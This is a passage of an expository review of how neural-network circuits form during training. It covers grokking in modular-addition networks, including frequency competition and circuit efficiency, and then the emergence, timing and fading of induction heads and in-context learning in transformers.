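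- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the key frequencies even for examples it had already memorised.
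- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The test loss suddenly dropped, and the total size of the weights fell sharply as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after most of the circuit had formed. During the plateau, the memorised part could still add wrong scores on unseen pairs and hide the growing circuit. But researchers could not have used the measures to predict the jump, because calculating them requires the final frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically build progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

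### How single neurons combine into an answer

The 2023 analysis did not explain how a large number of imprecise neurons together produce one exact answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, addressed this with a simpler network that had no attention and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They set p to 23 and, for their main experiments, trained on the whole table. Every neuron ended up with one dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. A neuron's input weight for the number x followed the wave cos(wx + φ), and its output weight for the candidate answer j followed cos(wj + ψ). The phases φ and ψ set where each wave starts, and ψ was twice φ.

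The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. The neuron receives the sum of the two waves:

cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) = 2·cos(w(x − y)/2)·cos(w(x + y)/2 + φ)

Squaring this produces a wave in x + y with phase 2φ, so an output wave with phase 2φ lines up with it. Multiplying by the output weight gives the neuron's contribution to the score of candidate j:

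cos²(w(x − y)/2) · [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2·cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful score from the rotation method. The other two are noise that depends on φ. Suppose four neurons share a frequency and have phases of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Their values of 2φ are spread evenly around the circle, and their values of 4φ alternate between opposite directions, so each noise term sums to zero across the four neurons. The useful term doesn't depend on φ, so its sum is four times its value for one neuron. He and colleagues call this majority voting. In their trained network, the phases within each frequency group were spread almost uniformly and the neurons had similar strengths, as the cancellation requires.

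The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, it is 0.39 at the first frequency, 0.05 at the second and 0.81 at the third, so neurons with the second frequency contribute almost nothing for that pair. Adding up all the frequencies evens out the useful score but leaves two false peaks, at 2x and 2y. With p = 23, the scores for 3 + 5 are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer (8), 4.75 for each false peak (6 and 10), and −1 for every other number. The right answer still has the highest score, and the network assigns it a higher probability as the weights grow.

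ReLU neurons can do the same job because ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. The z part cancels across the spread of phases, and |z|, like z², has the same value for a sum and its negative. He and colleagues checked this by replacing ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |z| or z² but fell to about 4 per cent with z or z³, roughly the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

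They also built networks by hand from 128 neurons of fixed strength, to test how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and almost zero with all 11. When they kept all 11 frequencies but restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than uniform guessing.

### The race between frequencies

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. The misalignment D is 2φ − ψ, the amount by which the phases miss the doubling rule. For squaring neurons with very small weights, He and colleagues derive

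dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β − α²/β)·sin D

In this early period the equations for one frequency don't involve the others, so the frequencies grow independently and the fastest one comes to dominate the neuron. A frequency grows at full speed when D is zero, at half speed when D is 60 degrees and not at all when D is 90 degrees. Above 90 degrees it shrinks at first, while D moves towards zero. Larger waves grow faster, and their D also moves towards zero faster.

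Small initial differences between frequencies become large, as they did between the deeper linear pathways that competed for a pattern. For aligned frequencies with α² = 2β², the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², the same form as the growth law for three-layer pathways, so a frequency that starts larger increases its lead. When all the frequencies start at the same size, He and colleagues show that the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

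The proofs cover the beginning of training for networks with squaring neurons trained on the full addition table. Squaring neurons train badly, because a few of them grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. ReLU neurons train reliably but don't keep to a single frequency; a neuron whose main frequency is 1 also picks up small amounts of frequencies such as 3 and 5.

### Memorising with the same waves

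To study grokking, He and colleagues trained the ReLU network with weight decay on 75 per cent of the table. They also found three stages, but these don't coincide with the three phases in the transformer.

In the first stage, which lasted about 2,200 steps, the network fitted all its training examples and reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy on the test set. The test figure is misleading because the network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. It got a test pair right if it had trained on the reversed pair, and failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order. During this stage it first memorised the pairs that appeared in training in both orders, while its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and then it learned those too.

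In the second stage, the loss gradient kept the weights growing while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. From around step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay caused most of the remaining change in the weights, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100 per cent.

The frequencies were already competing while the network memorised. He et al. describe the memorising network as a perturbed version of the final solution, in which each neuron has a leading frequency and others that fit the particular training examples. Memorisation and the general method shared neurons in this network. It is still useful to distinguish a memorising circuit from a general one, but they need not be in separate parts of the network.

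### Deriving the waves from the data

He and colleagues broke the weights down into frequencies because earlier work had found frequencies in trained networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tried to derive the frequencies from the training data instead.

The analysis starts from how often each second number occurs with each answer, for a given first number. In modular addition, each first number corresponds to a different shift around a circle of numbers. If the first number is 3, for example, the answer is always the second number moved three places around the circle. Shifting a wave around the circle changes only its phase, and waves are the only basic patterns that keep their form under every such shift. The waves are therefore the shifts' shared eigenvectors. When the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient contains these shifts, so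 each frequency evolves almost independently of the others.

The same statistics explain why the curvature of a neuron's activation function matters. Knowing only one of the two numbers leaves every answer equally likely. The linear part of a neuron's response therefore contributes nothing to the leading gradient on the full table, and learning depends on the squared part. Networks with squaring neurons generalised well, while those with tanh neurons, which have no squared part near zero, generalised poorly.

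Wang and colleagues checked their simplified equations against a real network with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93 per cent of those it was the predicted one. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right about a third of the time, so the agreement is good, though the sample is only about 25 neurons. They also applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers from 0 to 63. From the statistics, they predicted a different set of patterns, the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before scaling, and training produced those patterns. This result is stronger evidence for the theory because the predicted patterns were not the familiar waves.

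In this analysis, a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before weight decay shrinks it away. The experiments used p = 113 and gave a tenth of the training pairs random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training pairs and got no test examples right. With a little weight decay, it was almost perfect on the correctly labelled pairs, the randomly labelled pairs and the test set, so it had learned the general method and memorised the exceptions. More weight decay removed the exceptions but kept the method, and still more prevented learning. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

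### Why the general circuit wins

A network that has memorised its training set has little error left to correct. An exchange in February 2022, before anyone had published the rotation circuit, addressed why such a network goes on to learn a general method.

*Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum (Pope, 2022), argued that gradient descent favours circuits that handle more of the training examples. On this account, a circuit that answers many examples correctly is reinforced by each of them, while one that memorises a single example is reinforced only by that example and gradually damaged by training on the others. Pope expected small circuits to merge gradually into more general ones until a single circuit computed the whole function. Pope was criticising an earlier explanation by Rohin Shah, who thought that a memorising function is complicated and never becomes fully confident. It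 might give the right answer a probability of 0.95, while the simple general function easily reaches 0.99. In Shah's explanation, training wanders until it finds the general function and then moves quickly towards it.

Pope objected that the change was not quick. In the division example of Power and colleagues, it took about 770,000 steps and looked sudden only because the graph used a logarithmic scale. Shah replied that progress was slow because the gradients were tiny once the network had memorised its examples, and so predicted that multiplying the learning rate after grokking had started would speed it up in proportion. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the transition from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's runs, however, a tenfold increase prevented the network from generalising fully and a fiftyfold increase helped, and both made training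 accuracy collapse at first. Lieberum then found that raising the rate never helped with permutations, and that raising it fivefold partway through modular division destroyed the progress already made, after which Shah gave up the prediction.

The experiments did not settle the wider disagreement. Pope's idea resembles the advantage of shared pathways in the routing task, where a weight that served more routes grew faster. But on its own, that advantage would make the general circuit appear first, and in grokking it appears late. Pope's answer was that memorising circuits are easier to form but harder to keep. The later measurements fit well with his view that progress is gradual. They fit less well with his idea that small circuits merge, because Nanda and colleagues found that the final frequencies grew alongside a memorised solution, which disappeared afterwards.

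Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed the idea of a confident, simple solution into a testable theory. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores that it produces for a given amount of weight, measured by the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

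where α now sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the right answer's score rises, even when every training answer is already correct, so it pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit that gets more score from the same weight can reduce both terms. Training therefore strengthens it and weakens the other one, without needing any errors on the training examples.

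The theory requires three conditions. The general circuit must work on unseen examples where the memorising one fails, it must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation that replaced real circuits with two fixed lookup tables. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, as in the two-weight network, so they could make a table learn more slowly by starting it with a smaller number. With all three conditions met, the test loss fell late. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't explain why a real general circuit is slow to form.

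The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each new example, while a general circuit does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for each unit of score the memorising circuit needs 0.01 units of squared weight per example and the general circuit needs 20 in total. With 1,000 examples, the memorising circuit needs 10 units and is more efficient. With 4,000, it needs 40, and the general circuit is more efficient. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

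This led to predictions that nobody had tested:

- **Ungrokking.** If a network that has learned the general method continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorisation becomes the cheaper solution. The network should return to it and fail on unseen pairs, although training has only removed examples and introduced nothing new.
- **Partial grokking**, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a mixture can survive and test accuracy can rise late but stop short of 100 per cent.

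Varma and colleagues observed both ungrokking and partial grokking, with test accuracy levelling off at 83 per cent in their example of the latter. Ungrokking is especially good evidence, because a theory in which training drifts until it reaches the general solution doesn't explain why the network would later lose that solution. They also predicted that the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, because changing the strength changes the penalty on both circuits alike.

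But explicit weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues trained their best-known example, the division run, without any. They did find weight decay the most effective of the aids they tried, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. The networks of Nanda and colleagues, however, did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. In some runs, random batches or the behaviour of the optimiser may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

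### The clock and the pizza

Training on the same task can produce different circuits, so findings from one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) contrasted two solutions that both place the numbers on a circle. In the clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described, the network multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles. The strength of the result does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In the pizza, the network adds the coordinates of the two points. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the combined angle, and a further nonlinear step turns this into a score for the sum.

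The midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two points move further apart, so the pizza method gives a weak signal for some pairs. The factor cos(w(x − y)/2) in the equation for a single neuron represents this effect. According to He and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues identified it as the method's weakness. The network that He and colleagues present also adds its inputs before the nonlinear function, and it uses other frequencies to cover the pairs for which one is weak.

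McCracken and colleagues claimed in the title of a 2025 paper to have uncovered "a universal abstract algorithm" for modular addition. Whether this conflicts with the clock and the pizza depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Both solutions put the numbers on circles, work at several frequencies and add up the scores. The mathematics of Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect these similarities, because the waves come from the shifts in the data and not from a particular architecture. The details vary more. The transformer for p = 113 used five of its 56 frequencies, the wide network for p = 23 used all 11, and the initial weights affect which frequency each neuron gets. A researcher who knows the common method would know what to look for in a new network, but would still have to find which neurons carry which frequency and how they combine the two inputs.

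### Natural data

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced delayed generalisation, or grokking, in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, Liu's team controlled the effect through the size of the initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on weight size. Beyond a certain size, larger weights leave the training loss low but raise the test loss. A network can therefore fit its examples with large weights and generalise only later, once those weights have shrunk.

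A late jump in test accuracy is not evidence of a hidden circuit. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. They suggest it may occur in any model where error and complexity guide the search for a solution. The evidence that the addition network changed its mechanism comes from the frequencies and the ablations.

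Unlike most data, the addition table follows one exact rule, with a symmetry that mathematicians already understood, and researchers can check all p² cases. Even an exact rule does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Power and colleagues found that their networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Natural language mixes rules with facts that follow from no rule, such as the capital of a country, and a network can only memorise those facts. A critical dataset size, above which a general circuit replaces memorisation, therefore makes sense for addition but not for such facts.

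Shah suggested in 2022 that simple mathematical tasks may allow only two solutions, memorisation and the true rule, whereas language and images offer many partly general patterns that a network can combine gradually. Networks trained on language or images would then improve smoothly instead of grokking. The addition experiments cannot test this, since they leave out the intermediate patterns. They also train the network on only one task, while a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else it learns from text. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work for a single small circuit.

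## How a circuit with several parts forms: induction heads

The neurons in an addition network work in parallel, each contributing a little to the answer. Other circuits are chains, in which one part produces information that a later part uses. The best-studied chain is the induction circuit in transformers, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. It is one source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions without any change to its weights.

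### Matching and copying

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C followed B earlier, so C is a good guess for the next token. The circuit makes this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it fetches the token one place back and adds a record of it to the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
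|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | C | A |

The second is the induction head. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, B, and its keys come from the records. The record at position 3 is B, so the head takes most of its input from there. It copies the token at position 3 itself, C, and raises C's score. The same steps work for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training.

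Neither head helps much with repeated text on its own. The earlier head's records have no use here until a later head reads them, and without them the later head has nothing to match, so it copies a blend of tokens from many positions. Each head's gradient therefore depends on how well the other already works, as in the two-weight network. The loss stays on a plateau while both heads are weak and drops quickly once both begin to work.

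In natural language, a previous-token head is somewhat useful on its own, because the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model that developed previous-token heads in one stage of training and induction heads in the next. The previous-token head may therefore be partly in place before the induction head starts to form.

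### The 2022 evidence

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. At that level, the right token received about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models, which cannot chain two attention heads, showed none of these changes.

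The models' predictions changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" design, each key is an adjustable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key. This provides the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Changing when the circuit can form tests whether its formation causes the ability, while ablating a head in a finished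 model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, as Barez and colleagues point out.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning was strongest for small models. In small attention-only models, ablation showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints for each of the large ones. They also considered whether the models were learning to combine layers in general at this point in training, with induction heads as only one result. The one-layer experiment counts against this as a complete explanation, since a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, but it cannot rule out other mechanisms in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed models' ability to learn tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads.

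### Three interacting sub-circuits

A plateau followed by a drop in the loss suggests that several parts must work together, but the loss curve doesn't show what those parts are. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the parts separately by clamping, or fixing chosen activations throughout training. Clamping one part to its ideal behaviour from the first step lets the rest of the network train as though that part had already formed.

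The transformer had two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third picture from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise them. It first learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it about 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

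A simplified version of their toy model shows what clamping should reveal. Let the strengths of three parts be a, b and c, let the output be a·b·c, and let the target be 1. Each strength starts at 0.1 unless the experimenter clamps it to 1. With the growth laws from the earlier examples, the output reaches a given share of the target at these times:

| Parts still to be learned | Output at the start | 10% | 50% | 90% |
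|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 7.95 | 9.15 | 9.96 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |
| One | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.20 |

With three parts to learn, the output stays below 10 per cent for about four-fifths of the time it takes to reach 90 per cent. With only one part, the error shrinks smoothly from the start, without this plateau. Researchers can therefore keep clamping parts of a real circuit until the plateau disappears. Any part that still shows a plateau when learned alone probably contains further parts that depend on each other.

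Singh and colleagues applied this test to a network with one active head in its second layer. Clamping only where the previous-token head looked left the plateau and drop much as they were. Clamping everything the first layer did shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When they clamped the whole matching operation, so that the network had to learn only copying, the loss fell smoothly. When they clamped copying instead, a short plateau remained, and it almost disappeared once they clamped the first layer as well. They concluded that three sub-circuits interact:

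- The first layer finds the previous token and records it.
- The induction head matches its query to that record.
- The induction head copies the label to the output.

Changing the data showed that copying can also cause the delay, although earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two parts and assumed that copying was easy. Adding more classes of character slowed the learning of the match but not of the copy, and adding more labels had the opposite effect.

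The finished network also had more induction heads than it needed. The strongest one reached about 98 per cent accuracy with the other second-layer heads switched off, and the others together did about as well without it. Any second-layer head could learn the task alone, but training took longer. Three previous-token heads fed into the induction heads, but the two groups were not paired one to one. Ablating a single weaker induction head had almost no effect because the other induction heads could compensate.

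### From a full network to three numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the same three parts through a mathematical analysis with a different starting point. They studied a two-layer transformer that had to give the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. They simplified the network so that each head's output stayed separate from the rest of the stream. The simplified network has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vector for one item, or 114,688 weights when D = 64.

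They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the network. Each way corresponds to one number that scales a fixed pattern in the weight matrices. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the full data distribution, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves that distribution unchanged. Networks trained on random batches also ended up with the predicted structure. Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

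- α makes each label position take information from the item before it.
- β makes the final item match the label position that holds a record of the same item.
- γ sends the label from that position to the output.

These numbers correspond to recording, matching and copying. When the experimenters froze the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so in this network the circuit could form without the other parts.

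Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order, which follows from the chain rule. When all three are zero, each head spreads its attention evenly, so the second head retrieves a blend that contains a little of the right label, and increasing γ reduces the loss. Changing β affects the output only once γ is above zero, and changing α affects it only once β is too. Copying (γ) therefore starts first, then matching (β), then the accurate record of the previous item (α). In the small language model, previous-token heads came first instead, perhaps because they had other uses there.

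The time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples that time. In a longer list, the right label makes up a smaller share of the initial blend, which weakens the first gradient.

### When the circuit forms, and from which text

In language models, however, longer contexts bring the circuit forward when time is counted in training steps. A language model learns from every position in a text, not just the last, and longer texts contain more repetition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in each text, C. They marked emergence at the first bend in a score that measures how strongly the best head attends to the right position in a repeated random sequence. Their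 fitted formulas are

training steps until emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training tokens until emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch reduces the steps by 23 per cent but increases the tokens by 55 per cent. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but some of that agreement is automatic because B and C are used to calculate both counts.

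Aoyama and colleagues varied how many stretches of training text contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping B and C fixed. More repetition made the score rise faster after emergence but did not significantly change when the rise began. It also mattered how reliably the same second token followed the first when the first recurred. Induction heads did not form within a billion tokens when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the stretches contained a repeated pair.

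Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the circuit to specific training text in four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million weights. They used influence functions to estimate how much an induction head's performance would change if one training sample counted slightly more, using only that head's weights in the calculation. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of repeated nonsense. The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

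The researchers then retrained the models to check the estimates. Blocking updates from the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while adding copies of those samples made the heads form faster. Doing the same with equal numbers of random samples had almost no effect. The researchers also replaced influential samples with influential ones from other points in training. The resulting scores differed by more than three standard errors from the scores after random replacements, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the exact sample or its timing.

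However, no small set of samples was essential. Models trained with some samples deleted or duplicated eventually reached similar induction scores, and the scores still rose when Chen and colleagues blocked updates from a random 95 per cent of samples. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but intervening directly on the heads would give stronger evidence, because repetitive text also trains the rest of the model.

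### Timing in larger models

Besides induction heads, training also produces attention sinks, in which a head directs most of its attention to the first token, whatever that token is. If a single event reorganised a model's attention, sinks and induction heads would appear together.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared them in three models with about a billion active weights. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, while OLMoE selects among 64 groups of weights called experts. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right position at least 50 times as much attention as an average other position. This table gives the first sampled checkpoint at which each model reached two milestones:

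| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo and OLMoE, sinks became dominant 11 to 21 times later than the induction circuit formed. The gap is less clear in Pythia, where 11 per cent of heads were already sinks at 6 billion tokens. OLMo's sinks spread abruptly, from 7 to 70 per cent of heads between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, while OLMoE's spread gradually.

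The induction dates are too imprecise for the sink comparison to support a claim about data. Xu says OLMo and OLMoE share a training dataset that differs from Pythia's, which might explain their later dates. But the earliest available OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so OLMoE's circuit could have formed well before then. In a separate measurement on Pythia, one head was already far above the threshold at about 2 billion tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives roughly 0.8 billion tokens as the start of the rise. Pythia also differs from OLMo in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

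The number of induction heads settled early, but some heads later lost the role and others took it on. Of the heads that qualified either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third qualified both times. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from more than 150 times the average attention to 3 times or less. Some heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, and ablating them no longer affected induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which detect earlier copies of the current token, and the circuit still depended on them. Finding the mechanism in an early checkpoint therefore does not necessarily identify the heads that will implement it later.

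### How heads come to differ

Attention heads in one layer have the same design and differ at first only in their random weights. Wang and colleagues tracked how they diverge in a two-layer language model, using the local learning coefficient. This is a measure of how precisely training has had to set the weights. Take all the nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount t. Halve t, and see how much the volume of those settings shrinks. If each halving multiplies the volume by r, then as t approaches zero the coefficient is

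λ = −log₂(r)

| Increase in loss near the current weights | Volume shrinks to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 71% | 0.5 |
| w⁴ (a flatter valley) | 84% | 0.25 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 50% | 1 |

Here w is the distance of a weight from its current value. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A higher λ means the model depends on more finely set weights, so researchers treat λ as a measure of complexity.

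The *refined* coefficient applies this to one part of a model by varying only that part's weights, or to one kind of data by measuring the loss only on that data. Calculating volumes in a real model is impractical, so researchers estimate the coefficient by changing the weights at random and recording how much the loss increases.

The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common combinations of tokens. In the second layer, induction heads had lower coefficients than memorising heads. This makes sense because a short rule needs less information than a long list of phrases.

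The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training, but on computer code one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other. Ablating that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters most. The two heads performed the same operation but had partly specialised in different kinds of text.

The theory behind the estimate assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values. Like the progress measures for modular addition, the coefficient has not yet predicted a transition in advance, as Barez and colleagues note.

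### Several circuits in succession

Copying works only if the answer is already in the context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small transformer on a problem where copying is not enough. The same 64 items had different randomly assigned labels in each of three tasks. The network was given four items with their labels from one task and then had to label a new item, which required inferring which task applied and recalling the new item's label in that task. The researchers call this in-context meta-learning.

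Accuracy rose in three steps, and the heads' attention patterns changed at each one:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the new item |
| 2 | about 75% | The new item and the labels in the context |
| 3 | 100% | Each item paired with its label |

In the first phase, the network had three possible answers for each item and no information about the task, so it was correct about a third of the time. The third circuit starts by combining each label with the item before it, much as a previous-token head does.

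The second circuit did surprisingly well without information about which label belonged to which item. Suppose, in a simplified version, that there are two tasks and nine items, and that every item in a task has a different label. The new item then has two possible labels, one from each task. If one of them appears in the context, it already belongs to another item in the current task, so the other must be right. With four of the other eight items in the context, this happens half the time. The network can identify the right label in those cases and guesses between the two in the rest, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. Minegishi and colleagues found that this kind of calculation closely matched real networks with various numbers of items. A circuit like this could also help explain why language models often still do well when experimenters randomise the labels in a prompt's examples.

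### Why in-context learning can fade

Training can also remove an ability it has produced. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) again used the task with pictures and labels, but gave each of 12,800 classes a permanent label. One of the two examples in each sequence always belonged to the same class as the final picture, so the network could either find the answer from that example or learn the labels over time.

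To tell these strategies apart, the experimenters swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, as an induction circuit would. Later it gave the permanent label despite the swap. By then it had learned which label went with each class, but it still had to find that label in the context and copy it. When the right label was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance.

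Both strategies used the same second-layer heads to select and copy a label. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped taking information from the previous token and began taking it from the current one. Combining weights from different checkpoints confirmed this. In checkpoints from after the initial circuit had formed, replacing the second layer with its final version made little difference. Freezing the first layer at any point kept the network on the strategy it was using at that point.

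The later strategy had also helped the earlier one form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if it was given the second layer of a network that was using the label-finding strategy at the end of training. The researchers also took second layers from networks trained on data that allowed only label-finding. These layers helped only if they were taken after between about 10 and 32 million training sequences.

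Singh and colleagues reproduced the sequence of events with a small mathematical model. The in-context strategy has parts a, b and c, and the label-finding strategy has parts d, b and c. The model minimises

(in-context error + μ) × (label-finding error) + α × (size of a)² × (size of d)²

Because the two strategies share parts b and c, each helps the other form. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d, the two uses of the first layer. The researchers made d larger than a so that d learns more slowly, and the in-context strategy therefore grows first. But if μ is above zero, even a perfect in-context strategy leaves some loss that a perfect label-finding strategy would remove, so d eventually grows and a shrinks back to zero.

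If μ is zero, the faster strategy has no such disadvantage and should last. The researchers tested this by using an exact copy of the final picture as the example in the context, instead of another drawing from the same class. This made matching easier, and in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer. Fading therefore depends on whether another strategy eventually fits the data better. The three language models that Xu studied kept their induction circuits to the end of training, even as individual heads changed.

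### Is it a phase transition?

Olsson and colleagues called the sudden change a phase change and compared it to melting ice. Part of the suddenness comes from the choice of measurement. A prediction counts as accurate only if the right token ranks first, so a rise from 50,257th place to second doesn't change the accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated sequences jumped slightly later than the average rank of the right token and the heads' attention scores did. In Pythia, Xu saw the outputs of the head that would become the top induction head grow much more varied at 0.5 billion training tokens, before the head had begun to attend to the right positions.

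But some jumps remain even with better measurements. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their transformer several heads, different heads developed different circuits in parallel and accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. We therefore cannot infer from a smooth loss curve that circuits formed gradually, or from a sharp one how many parts were involved.

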